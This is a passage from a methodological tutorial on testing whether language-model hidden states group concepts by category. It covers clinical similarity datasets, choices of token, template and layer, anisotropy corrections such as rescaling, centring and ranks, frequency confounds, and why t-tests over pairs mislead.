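Two things are similar if they are of the same kind, like a whale and a dolphin, and related if they are connected, like a needle and thread. *Heart failure* and *pulmonary oedema* are related but not similar. Ratings by doctors can show how strongly two diseases are connected, which ICD chapters can't.

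The best-known set is UMNSRS, from the University of Minnesota. To build it, a physician chose 724 pairs of disorders, symptoms and drugs, ranging from unrelated to closely related (Pakhomov, McInnes and colleagues, 2010, *Semantic Similarity and Relatedness between Clinical Terms*). Nearly all the terms are single words. The drugs mostly appear under their brand names, because generic names of drugs with similar effects tend to look and sound alike.

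Eight medical residents then rated the pairs, four for similarity and four for relatedness. For each pair, they had four seconds to touch a point on a screen, which gave a score from 0 to 1,600. All four similarity raters scored 566 of the pairs, and all four relatedness raters scored 587. For example, *obesity* and *diabetes* have a score of 1,142, while *cataracts* and *insulin* have a score of 391, according to *Projection Word Embedding Model With Hybrid Sampling Training for Classifying ICD-10-CM Codes*.

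The similarity and relatedness ratings had a correlation of 0.80 on the 457 pairs with complete answers for both. The residents judged some pairs dissimilar but somewhat related, and none similar but unrelated. For pairs that span two categories, a tester can choose those that score low on both scales and set aside those with low similarity but high relatedness.

The ratings are noisy, though. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.47 for similarity and 0.50 for relatedness. Raters agreed more about how similar two drugs (0.63) or two disorders (0.56) were than about a symptom and a drug (0.24), probably because it's unclear what would make a symptom and a drug similar. Comparing disorders with disorders is therefore safer. There are also smaller subsets of 401 and 430 pairs with an agreement of 0.73, according to Hugging Face's script for loading the data, *umnsrs.py*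 (2022).

EHR-RelB is larger, with 3,630 pairs, but it suits this test less well. *A Hybrid Approach to Measure Semantic Relatedness in Biomedical Concepts* (2021) explains that the pairs in EHR-RelB are concepts that often occur together in patient records, and the tester wants to exclude such co-occurrence. In addition, 89% of EHR-RelB's concepts have multi-word names, compared with 2% in UMNSRS.

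Most researchers use the rated pairs without categories, correlating the pairs' cosines with their ratings. Ahmed, Wu and Botev (2025) did this with the 566 similarity pairs in *Evaluating Embedding Frameworks for Scientific Domain*. Their best result, a correlation of 0.50, came from a Word2Vec model they trained on about 2.5 million scientific abstracts. However, the score leaves out 189 of the pairs because the model's vocabulary lacked at least one term in each. A fair comparison between models has to use only the pairs that all of them cover. The transformers did poorly, including SciBERT, a model trained on scientific text. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a surrounding sentence to give each term context.

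## Getting a vector for each concept out of the model

Hidden states vary by layer and context, and a name split into several tokens has a hidden state for each token. The tester therefore has to choose which kind of vector to use, which tokens and layer to read, and what text to put before the name. Any of these choices can change the similarity gap, so it is best to make them before computing any cosines.

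### Input vectors and hidden states

The input vector is the easiest to get, because the tester only has to look up a row in the embedding matrix. It is a reasonable choice for everyday words. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, found that grouping such words by their input vectors alone gives roughly the same groups that people use.

Names are harder because the matrix has rows only for tokens. Barenholtz found that 97% of the names in a collection of places and historical figures span several tokens in the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open models, with a median of three. The input vector of the last token then represents only part of the name. If *Minneapolis* and *Indianapolis* both end in the token *apolis*, their last tokens have the same input vector and a cosine of 1, whatever the rest of each name is. Unembeddings have the same problem, since there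 is also one per token.

Averaging the input vectors of all the tokens in a name helps, but the model still has to combine them in later layers. Barenholtz's probe for the year a historical figure died explained 34% of the variation using the last token's input vector, 52% using the average and 70% using a later layer.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how this assembly works. They took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token, split them artificially into pieces, and compared the hidden state of the last piece with that of the intact word. In the second of the model's 32 layers, the attention step moves a weak signal from the first piece to the last, and the feedforward step combines it with the information already at the last piece. Across twelve models, this happened mostly in the first 6% to 30% of the layers.

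The model sometimes fails to combine the pieces of a split word. *Folder*, split into *fo* and *lder*, reached a cosine of 0.94 with the intact word, but *food*, split into *fo* and *od*, reached only 0.51. When *advanced* was split into *advance* and *d*, the model's likely continuations included *raft* and *iet*, as if the *d* were the start of *draft* or *diet*. Names that the tokenizer always splits may do better, because their pieces appeared together in training. Busigin and Pinter couldn't test such names because they have no intact version for comparison.

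### Which tokens to read

In a left-to-right model, only the last of a name's tokens can draw on the whole name, so many researchers read the hidden state there. Reading it further along the text works worse. *NER Retriever* (2025), a study of searching for names by type, compared a name's last token with the marker at the end of the text. The last token scored 0.19 on a measure of search precision, and the end marker scored 0.03.

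The main alternative is to average the hidden states of all the name's tokens. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model can reproduce a name better from this average than from the last token's hidden state. Across eight templates and eight models, Shani and colleagues compared ways of combining tokens and found that the average agreed most consistently with human categories.

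But being able to reproduce a name is not clearly an advantage here, because the tester doesn't want spelling to affect the result. In a left-to-right model, averaging the hidden states of a name's tokens makes spelling affect it directly. "He lives in San Diego" and "He lives in San Antonio" are identical up to *San*, so the hidden state of *San* is also identical at every layer. Suppose that *Diego* and *Antonio* are one token each, and that the hidden states of *San*, *Diego* and *Antonio* are equally long and at right angles to one another. The cosine between the hidden states of the two last tokens is 0, but the cosine between the two averages is 0.5, entirely because both include *San*.

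The last token is therefore safer when names in the same category often start the same way. Spelling can still affect it, because a shared ending such as *-itis* adds its input vector to the running sum.

The first position in the text needs special care, since a token there can attend only to itself. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary produce extremely large numbers in the middle layers when they come first, regardless of the token's meaning. These numbers dominate the cosine. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0, but if both gain a third number of 1,000, it rises to 0.99998. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even random word pairs had cosines of about 1.000 until the researchers left the first position out of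 their averages.

Some tokenizers put a special start token in the first position. With other tokenizers, the tester should put some text before the name. Full stops and line breaks can produce the same large numbers as the first token, so the average should cover only the name's own tokens.

### What text to put around the name

In a left-to-right model, words after a name don't affect its vector, so "Examples of Lyon include" gives "Lyon" the same vector as "Examples of Lyon". Two of Shani and colleagues' eight templates differ only in a space after the final full stop, so in such a model they also give the word the same vector. When Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues studied how context changes a word's vector in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025), they made almost all their changes before the word for this reason.

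*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) describes a way around the limit, which is to give the model the same sentence twice and take the vector from the name's second mention, where the model can use everything in the first copy. This is risky for a test of knowledge. If the sentence says that Lyon is in eastern France, the vector may reflect the country because the sentence has just supplied it.

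In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) compared three ways of getting a word's vector from ten models: using the bare word, using the question "What is the meaning of the word X?", and averaging over 50 sentences from the web. They then trained linear probes on the vectors to predict 58 properties of words, such as how concrete or how pleasant people find them. The question and the 50-sentence average both gave better predictions than the bare word on every property. The average did slightly better than the question, but Tikhomirova and Wulff doubt that the difference justifies the extra computing.

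**One template or many sentences.** Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, reached a different ranking using cosines. They asked eight models which two of 16 candidates were most related to a given noun, repeating this until each of 5,000 nouns had appeared with all the others, and calculated the similarity between nouns from each model's answers. In the early and middle layers, these similarities correlated at 0.47 with the hidden-state cosines when the prompt asked about the word, but at only 0.31 when the vectors were averages over 50 sentences. They suggest that averaging dilutes the information about the word by mixing its senses and the topics of the sentences.

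The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a probe can give no weight to the numbers that reflect a sentence's topic, while a cosine includes them all. Schiekiera and colleagues' result is more relevant to the similarity gap. Natural sentences also add information about a concept's category, since many sentences about cherries mention other fruit. Using the same few neutral templates for every concept avoids this problem.

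**A prompt that asks for one word.** Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models*, introduced a method called PromptEOL. The prompt is:

This sentence: "[text]" means in one word: "

The tester reads the hidden state at the opening quotation mark that ends the prompt, where the model is about to predict the one-word summary. For "A jockey riding a horse", this hidden state was closest to the output vector for *equestrian*. When the prompt left out "in one word", the model tended to begin a longer explanation, and the closest word was an uninformative one such as *The*.

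Jiang and colleagues built the method for sentences, but it also works with names. *Cosine Similarity as Logits?* (Jinno, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) used it to test factual knowledge, adding a short description to distinguish things with the same name. In a similarity test, such a description could reveal the category.

PromptEOL reads one vector after the whole name, so there are no token vectors to combine. But that vector represents the word the model is about to produce. If that word is *fruit* for both *cherry* and *strawberry*, their vectors will be similar because of the shared answer, and the test comes close to asking the model for the category. If the word is *city* for both Lyon and Osaka, the gap between their vectors may shrink even though the model has information about which countries they are in. PromptEOL is therefore useful as a second measurement but a poor default.

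Small changes in wording can greatly affect the results. In an earlier version of the method for BERT, Jiang and colleagues removed one full stop from the template, and the correlation with people's ratings of sentence similarity fell from 0.73 to 0.34.

### Which layer to read

The final layer is usually a bad choice because its hidden state is used to predict the next token, and the likely next tokens are much the same after "He lives in Lyon" and "He lives in Osaka". *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) used layer 20 of a 32-layer Llama model to avoid this problem.

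Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the final layer was not the best for any property in any model. In the five left-to-right models, fewer than 1% of the best layers were in the last fifth. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) cites a comparison over 32 tasks in which middle layers also often did better than the final one. The original experiment with cities averaged the last four layers, so its small gap for GPT-2 may partly come from using layers too close to the end.

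The best layer depends on what the researchers measured and how:

| Study | What they compared with the vectors | Best layers |
|---|---|---|
| Shani and colleagues | Human categories | Middle to late |
| Schiekiera and colleagues, prompts about the word | The model's own choices of related words | About 30% of the way up |
| Schiekiera and colleagues, average of 50 sentences | The same choices | About 72% of the way up |

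Shani and colleagues' measure is the closest to the similarity gap, because they grouped the vectors and compared the groups with human-made categories. The best depth still varies. In OLMo-7B, a model with public snapshots from its training, it moved from layer 29 to layer 23 during training. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how models represent concepts when the prompt contains examples, and found that the shared structure emerged deeper in Qwen2.5 models than in Llama 3.

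A tester who tries every layer and reports the largest gap will overstate the result, because some layers score higher by chance. Barenholtz shows two ways to avoid this. The first is to choose the layer using data that are not used for the final result. Here, a tester could pick the layer with half of the categories and measure the gap on the other half. The second is to fix the layer in advance, as Barenholtz did for some tests by using the layer at 60% of the model's depth.

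### Treating a concept as a distribution

Reducing a concept to one vector hides how much its vector varies between contexts. Suppose two names each have the vector (1, 0) in one sentence and (0, 1) in another. Averaging the vectors first gives both names (0.5, 0.5), and the cosine between these averages is 1. Comparing each vector of one name with each vector of the other gives two cosines of 1 and two of 0, an average of 0.5.

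Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, described each concept with a whole distribution. For each of 16 concepts, such as *bird*, the method went like this:

1. GPT-4o wrote 5,000 texts about the concept and 5,000 texts that were not about it.
2. Zhao and colleagues drew 1,000 texts of each kind at random and fitted a linear probe to tell the two kinds apart from their hidden states.
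3. They kept the probe's weights as one vector for the concept.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 until they had 1,000 vectors.
5. They computed the mean and the spread of each number in the vectors, which together define a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

The method compares two concepts by drawing vectors from both distributions and averaging the cosines. Its main weakness here is that the vectors come from trained probes, so the test loses the advantage of fitting no weights. The distribution may also capture little of how a concept varies between uses. All 1,000 probes were trained on texts from the same set of 10,000, so much of the spread probably reflects which texts each probe got.

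Later researchers changed the shape of the distribution or dropped it. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses a distribution only over directions, which suits cosine similarity because neither depends on vector length. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) keeps all the directions in which a concept's hidden states vary, weighting each by how much they vary along it. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) also gives a concept several directions, but it defines a concept as a variable with several possible values, such as a person's profession.

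These methods mostly target properties of a text, such as sentiment, and need labelled or contrasting examples. A simpler version is enough for a list of cities or diseases. The tester keeps the vectors from each template separate, computes the gap within each template, and reports the average and range across templates.

### Closed models

Reading hidden states requires access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models don't provide. Shani and colleagues had to leave out GPT-5 and Claude for this reason.

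Some of these companies sell a text-embedding service, but its vectors can't substitute for the chatbot's, even if the developers built the service from a chat model. *Causal2Vec* (2025), for example, turns a language model into a text-embedding model by adding a small second network that processes the text in both directions and then training the language model further.

In Mahajan and colleagues' test of word analogies, OpenAI's ADA-002 service got 41% right, while the open models Llama 2 and Llama 3 got 14% and 5%. Part of the difference probably comes from how they extracted the vectors, because for the open models they input bare words and used the final layer, which are poor choices according to the later studies.

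A tester can still ask a closed chatbot which words are most related, a method Schiekiera and colleagues used. The similarities they derived from the answers had an average correlation of 0.43 with the hidden-state cosines across all layers and contexts. When the model instead free-associated, naming five words of its own, the correlation was only 0.18. Even 0.43 is too low for the answers to replace the hidden states, so the tester should report similarities derived this way as a finding about the chatbot's answers.

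### A default and its robustness checks

For a left-to-right model with open weights, these are sensible defaults, together with the variations to report:

| Choice | Default | Variations to report |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of vector | Hidden state | Average of the name's input vectors |
| Tokens | Last token of the name | Average of the name's hidden states |
| Text before the name | Three neutral templates, the same for all concepts | Bare name after a start token; PromptEOL |
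| Layer | About 60% of the depth, fixed in advance | All layers |
| Combining templates | Gap within each template, then the average | Each template's gap |

The templates have to suit every concept on the list. "They were talking about" works for both *cherry* and *Lyon*, while "This is a" works only for *cherry*. For BERT and similar models, which use the words on both sides of the name, the average over the name's tokens is the better default. With these models, the words after the name have to be the same for every concept too.

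With 32 layers, three templates and two ways of reading the tokens, the tester gets 192 gaps. The gap from the settings chosen in advance is the result, and the other 191 show how much that result depends on the settings. If the gap is large at one layer and close to zero at the layers on either side, it is probably an accident of the settings.

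## Making cosine similarities comparable

Cosine similarities from different models can't be compared directly, because the average cosine between unrelated texts varies from model to model. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports that two unrelated sentences have an average cosine of 0.02 in all-MiniLM-L6, a small text-embedding model, and 0.996 in GPT-2. Two names with a cosine of 0.90 can therefore be exceptionally close in all-MiniLM-L6 but further apart than a random pair in GPT-2.

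A high baseline also leaves little room for a similarity gap, as with RoBERTa-large in the city experiment. To compare gaps between models or layers, a tester has to measure the similarity between embeddings of unrelated items and correct for it.

### How similar unrelated items look

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine similarity between randomly sampled words in context, at each layer of three early models. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

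Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words have an average cosine of 0, the word's vector hardly changes with context, but if they average 0.99, its vectors differ more from each other than those of random words do. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-word average from the similarities measured in that layer. This correction makes a single cosine easier to interpret, but it doesn't change the similarity gap, because it lowers the within-category and across-category means by the same amount.

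Newer models vary just as much. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through three models and compared the hidden states of the last tokens. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, compared unrelated questions, averaging the hidden states over each question's tokens. Together with Parupudi's measurements on sentences, they give this picture:

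| Model | Vectors compared | Mean cosine of unrelated items | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Last token of a passage | About 0.2 | Schulte and Rügamer |
| Mistral-7B | Last token of a passage | About 0.2 | Schulte and Rügamer |
| Mistral-7B | Last token of a sentence | 0.47 | Parupudi |
| Pythia-6.9B | Last token of a passage | About 0.8 | Schulte and Rügamer |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Average over a question | 0.88 | Park and colleagues |
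| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Average over a question | 0.98 | Park and colleagues |

The two Mistral rows show that the baseline can vary within a single model. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a Mamba model, which is built differently from a transformer. For ten unrelated sentences, the mean cosine was 0.9999 using the model's final internal state and 0.453 using the average of its token outputs.

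A published baseline therefore can't replace one measured with the same model, layer, templates and tokens as the test. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two measures that are easy to copy. The first is the mean cosine of 10,000 random pairs at each layer. The second is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors, which is near 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they spread evenly. If the vectors are equally long, the square of the second measure almost exactly equals the first. A large difference between that square and the first measure means the lengths vary a lot.

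### How a shared component shrinks the gap

A simple model explains most of the effect. Suppose that every embedding has length 1, and add to each of them the same vector of length c, at right angles to all of them. For two embeddings with cosine s, the dot product rises from s to s + c², because the added parts contribute c² and don't interact with the rest. The squared length of each embedding rises from 1 to 1 + c². The cosine becomes:

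new cosine = (s + c²) / (1 + c²)

In the difference between two such cosines, the c² in the numerators cancels out:

new gap = old gap / (1 + c²)

In the 2021 experiment with cities, Word2Vec had a mean cosine of 0.51 within countries and 0.24 between countries. With c² = 9, these become 9.51/10 = 0.951 and 9.24/10 = 0.924, and the gap falls from 0.27 to 0.027. The new values resemble those of one of the language models in that experiment, although the vectors still contain the same information about countries and their cosines rank every pair in the same order.

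The random-pair baseline gives a rough estimate of the shrinkage. If unrelated items would average 0 without the shared component, their mean cosine b equals c²/(1 + c²), and the gap shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 − b), which is 1.25 for a baseline of 0.2 and 5 for a baseline of 0.8. With the baselines that Schulte and Rügamer measured, an underlying gap of 0.30 would appear as 0.24 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.06 in Pythia-6.9B.

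### The rescaled gap

The remedy for this kind of shrinkage is to divide by something that shrinks equally. The distance from the across-category mean to 1, the highest possible cosine, does:

rescaled gap = (within mean − across mean) / (1 − across mean)

Adding the shared component divides the numerator and denominator by 1 + c², so their ratio stays the same. For Word2Vec, the ratio is 0.27/0.76 = 0.355 before the change and 0.027/0.076 = 0.355 after. The average similarity of same-country pairs is therefore about 36% of the way from the average for different-country pairs to a perfect match.

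Liétard and colleagues reported only the raw gaps. Applying the formula to their published means gives the values below. The last column shows the range that rounding allows:

| Model | Gap | Rescaled gap | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.34 to 0.37 |
| BERT-large | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.32 to 0.37 |
| BERT | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.22 to 0.30 |
| RoBERTa | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.19 to 0.35 |
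| GPT-2 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0 to 0.17 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0 to 0.27 |

Rescaling removes most of Word2Vec's lead. Its raw gap is more than twice BERT-large's, but after rescaling, rounding alone could reverse their order. RoBERTa's raw gap is half of BERT's, but the two are level after rescaling. GPT-2 still does poorly, since the top of its range is below the bottom of the range for every other model except RoBERTa-large. The two smallest gaps are too imprecise to support many other conclusions, because a rounding error of 0.005 is large when the whole distance to 1 is 0.07 or 0.11. Rescaling from unrounded means would avoid this error.

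Rescaling also magnifies sampling error. Park and colleagues use a similar formula, (s − μ)/(1 − μ), where μ is the mean cosine of random pairs. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 1 − μ is only 0.021, so rescaling multiplies every difference by 48, including differences due to chance. For Llama-3.2-1B, 1 − μ is 0.0041 and the factor is 244. Park and colleagues used raw values when they plotted results by layer, because rescaling could exaggerate the results for lower layers.

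Their choice of μ has an advantage over the across-category mean when a test has several contrasts. That mean depends on which pairs the tester counts as across-category, so an easy contrast and a hard one are divided by different amounts. Dividing every gap in a layer by the same 1 − μ keeps the gaps in proportion and cancels a shared component equally well.

Neither version works if the shared component is stronger in some names than in others, which can happen when the tester averages over tokens. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, treat each token's hidden state as a shared vector plus random noise. Averaging over several tokens preserves the shared part while the noise partly cancels out, so longer texts look more alike whatever they say. For two unrelated names of n tokens each, their formula reduces to:

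expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + ρ/n)

Here ρ is the squared length of one token's noise divided by the squared length of the shared part. With ρ = 1, the expected cosine is 0.50 between two one-token names and 0.75 between two three-token names. Tokens within a real name are not independent, so the true effect is probably smaller. But in Mistral-7B, differences in token count accounted for 23% of the variation in cosine between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German translations. Reading only the last token or matching the categories on token count avoids this mechanism.

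### When a few numbers dominate

In the derivation, every word shares the same component. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports a more harmful form of anisotropy, in which a few dimensions account for most of the average cosine. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so each dimension's contribution can be measured. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 dimensions account for 97% of the average cosine between random tokens. In one layer of XLNet, a single dimension accounts for more than 99%. In Word2Vec, the largest share for any one dimension is 3%.

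The damage a dominant dimension does depends on whether it varies between words. If *cherry* and *strawberry* have the vector (1, 0) and *keyboard* and *monitor* have the vector (0, 1), the gap between within-category and across-category cosines is 1. Appending a 3 to all four vectors leaves the within-category cosines at 1 and raises the across-category cosines to 0.9. The gap falls to 0.1, but the rescaled gap is still 1.

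If the third number is instead 3 for *cherry* and *keyboard* and −3 for *strawberry* and *monitor*, each within-category cosine is −0.8 and the across-category cosines average 0. Both the gap and the rescaled gap are −0.8, although the first two numbers still separate the categories perfectly. Rescaling can't fix this because the third number has changed how the pairs rank by cosine.

This happens in real models too. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. For GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% after they deleted one dimension and 23% after three. For Word2Vec, it was still about 99% after five.

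The dimensions that dominate the cosine often respond to full stops or a token's position, and they affect the model's predictions less than they affect the cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel set single dimensions to zero and measured how much the predicted probabilities of words changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant dimensions had very little effect on the predictions. The mismatch between the dimensions' effects on the cosine and on the predictions was smaller in BERT.

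A high random-pair cosine doesn't show which kind of anisotropy a model has. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) points out that shifting all vectors by the same amount changes their average cosine but not IsoScore, a measure of how evenly the vectors use the available dimensions. Among Parupudi's models, E5-large, a text-embedding model, has a random-pair cosine of 0.70, but its most variable dimension holds only 0.2% of the variance. Mistral-7B has a lower cosine of 0.47, yet its most variable dimension holds 3.2%. Both the random-pair cosine and the most variable dimension's share of the variance are therefore worth checking.

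### Repairing the vectors

A tester can change the vectors and compute new cosines instead of rescaling the gap. The first four methods below need a reference set, which is a collection of vectors used to determine what to remove. Vectors for a few thousand ordinary words, taken with the same templates and layer as the concepts, would be enough. Using the concept list itself is convenient but can distort the result.

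To centre the embeddings, the tester averages the reference vectors and subtracts that average from every concept's vector. This removes a constant shared component. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centring lowered the mean cosine between cluster centres in Pythia-160m from 0.362 to 0.002. Centring doesn't always bring similarity down to zero. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) compared the average embeddings of groups of agents from one time step to the next. Centring lowered their cosine from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39, so some of the similarity was not due to the shared component.

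Unembeddings can need centring too. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that unembeddings had an average cosine of 0.518 with their mean vector.

If the mean is computed from the concept list, arithmetic partly determines the new cosines. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves that K centred vectors of equal length have a mean pairwise cosine of −1/(K − 1), whatever the model has learned. Abrahao used such averages as evidence in an earlier version of the paper but later withdrew the claim.

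For the 12 diseases in the medical example, the mean over all 66 pairs has to be −1/11, or about −0.09. If the 18 within-chapter pairs average 0.30, the 48 across-chapter pairs must average −0.24. The gap between these averages is still informative, since it would be about zero for randomly assigned chapters. But the negative across-chapter mean does not show that the model represents heart and lung diseases as opposites. Comparing category averages is more misleading, because with two categories of equal size, the centred averages point in exactly opposite directions even if the tester sorted the words at random.

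Centring also removes real content that all the reference items share. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) subtracts the average over 201 mathematical concepts from each concept's vector, which makes sense for comparing those concepts with one another. Likewise, subtracting the mean of a list of diseases is harmless when the question is about organ systems. Comparing diseases with cities requires subtracting the same mean from both groups, because subtracting each group's own mean would erase the difference between them.

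The benefit of centring can be small. Schiekiera and colleagues predicted the cosines between hidden states from other measures of word similarity, including the model's own answers. Centring raised the share of variation they explained at the best layers from 66.5% to 69.1%.

**Standardising the dimensions.** After subtracting the mean, the tester divides each dimension by its standard deviation, the typical size of its variation in the reference set. A dimension that ranges from −100 to 100 then counts no more than one that ranges from −1 to 1. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this and three other corrections by comparing cosines with people's similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Standardising worked best and helped in nearly all layers, but not in the early layers of BERT. Centring alone helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions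 vary too much.

Standardising gives every dimension the same weight, including any that contain only noise. It also can't isolate a dominant direction that spans many dimensions.

**Removing top principal components.** The tester subtracts the mean from each vector, then removes the vector's part along the top few principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the reference vectors vary most. Mu and Viswanath, who introduced this method as all-but-the-top, suggested removing one component for every 100 dimensions, or about seven for a vector of 768 numbers.

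The result depends on how many components the tester removes. In RoBERTa's last layer, removing one component matched human ratings better than removing seven, and in GPT-2's last layer no number helped significantly. Removing components can also delete the distinction the tester wants to measure. In a list of diseases and cities, the direction of greatest variation probably separates diseases from cities. Computing the components from general vocabulary instead of the test list makes this less likely.

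**Whitening** gives all directions equal variance, whereas standardising does this only for individual coordinates. The tester subtracts the mean, expresses each vector in terms of the principal components, and divides each component by its standard deviation. However, this inflates directions in which the reference vectors hardly vary.

Whitening also needs a large reference set, with many more vectors than dimensions. If the reference set is just the 12 disease vectors being compared, each with 4,096 dimensions, whitening gives every pair a cosine of exactly −1/11, unless some of the vectors are redundant. This is because the 12 centred vectors span only 11 directions, and equalising the variance in all of them puts the 12 points the same distance apart. The gap is then zero for any model and any choice of categories.

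**Comparing ranks.** The tester replaces each number in a vector with its rank within that vector, then correlates the two vectors' ranks. This is called Spearman correlation. The vectors (1, 2, 3, 100) and (3, 2, 1, 100) have a cosine of 0.9996, but their ranks, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (3, 2, 1, 4), have a correlation of 0.2, because ranking treats the 100 only as the highest number, regardless of its size.

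Ranks need no reference set, which makes them attractive for short lists. They improved the match with human ratings in every layer of every model that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, though often by less than standardising did. Ranks ignore the size of differences, so a tiny difference between two numbers can count as much as a large one. Ranking also doesn't entirely remove a shared component. If the last number is left out, the two vectors in the example have exactly opposite ranks and a correlation of −1.

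### When cosine is good enough

Parupudi tested how much the choice of similarity measure matters, using 19 models, 19 measures and seven datasets of sentence pairs. The models ranged from small text-embedding models to language models with 7 billion parameters. Parupudi scored each measure by its rank correlation with the datasets' labels, such as how similar two sentences are or whether one paraphrases the other.

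Parupudi classed a model as anisotropic if its most variable dimension held more than 1% of the variance. The results differed sharply between the two groups:

| | Nine anisotropic models | Ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Score with cosine | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Average gain from the best alternative | 0.055 | 0.001 |
| Score with cosine after removing ten components | 0.417 | About 0.59 |

Comparing ranks accounted for nearly all of the gain in the first group, at 0.053. Some of the other 18 measures, such as correlation and angle, put the pairs in almost exactly the same order as cosine similarity.

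Removing the top ten principal components from the anisotropic models cut the alternatives' advantage over cosine by 87%. Removing ten random directions cut it by only 10%, so the dominant directions were very likely the reason cosine had done worse. Even after the top components were removed, cosine scored far lower on these models than on the others. On the other models, removing the components lowered the score by 0.014, because their top directions contained useful information.

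The first group, the anisotropic models, is the relevant one for testing a language model's hidden states. It includes GPT-2, Pythia-410M, Mistral-7B and two Qwen2.5 models, while most of the second group are text-embedding models. But E5-Mistral, a text-embedding model, is anisotropic by this criterion, and multilingual BERT, an ordinary language model, is not, so it is safer to measure the variance than to rely on the type of model.

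Parupudi's scores show whether a measure ranks sentence pairs correctly, which is not quite the same as separating categories of names, and a gain of 0.055 in rank correlation doesn't correspond to any particular change in the similarity gap. Still, the results support reporting both means and the rescaled gap, then repeating the analysis with standardised vectors and with ranks. A gap found only in the raw cosines may come from a few dimensions that have little to do with the concepts. Choosing the repair that produces the largest gap would overstate the result, just as choosing the best layer would.

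### Frequent words

Some distortions depend on the word and can survive all of these corrections. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that BERT's cosines are systematically too low for frequent words. They used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, with expert labels for whether the word has the same meaning in both. For instance, *carry* means different things in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". They counted a pair as having the same meaning if its cosine was above 0.8, the threshold that worked best on their training examples. For the most frequent tenth of the words, experts judged 54% of the pairs to have the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above the threshold.

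The effect remained after Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of senses a word has, which tends to be higher for frequent words. It also appeared in pairs of different words, even when people had rated the pairs as equally similar. A likely reason is that the vectors of a frequent word are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, the researchers took ten occurrences and computed the radius of the smallest ball that contained all ten vectors. The radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency.

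Differences in name frequency can create a gap between the mean cosine within categories and the mean across them, even when category has no effect. Suppose two frequent names have a cosine of 0.60, two rare names 0.70, and a frequent and a rare name 0.65, whatever their categories. If one category has five frequent names and the other has ten rare ones, there are 10 frequent pairs and 45 rare pairs within the categories. The within-category mean is then 0.68 and the across-category mean is 0.65, a gap of 0.03. If the categories were the same size, the overall gap would be zero, but the rare category would still have a gap of 0.05 and the frequent one a gap of −0.05.

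A simple correction for frequency doesn't help much. When Zhou and colleagues added frequency to a linear formula that predicts people's ratings from the cosine, the formula explained 44.6% of the variation, up from 44.3%. They suggested that repairs such as standardising might reduce the distortion but did not test this. Drawing every category from the same frequency bands is still safer.

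## Testing whether the gap is larger than chance

Sorting concepts into groups almost always produces some gap, because two averages are rarely exactly equal. The tester therefore has to find out how large a gap meaningless groups would produce.

### Why a t-test over pairs is wrong

A t-test compares the difference between two averages with its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. The standard error shrinks as the number of observations grows, and there are so many pairs that almost any gap looks significant. The 3,527 cities in the original experiment make 6,218,101 pairs. If 200,000 of them are within a country and the cosines have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the gap is about 0.0001. A gap of 0.001, a tenth of GPT-2's, would then be almost nine standard errors from zero.

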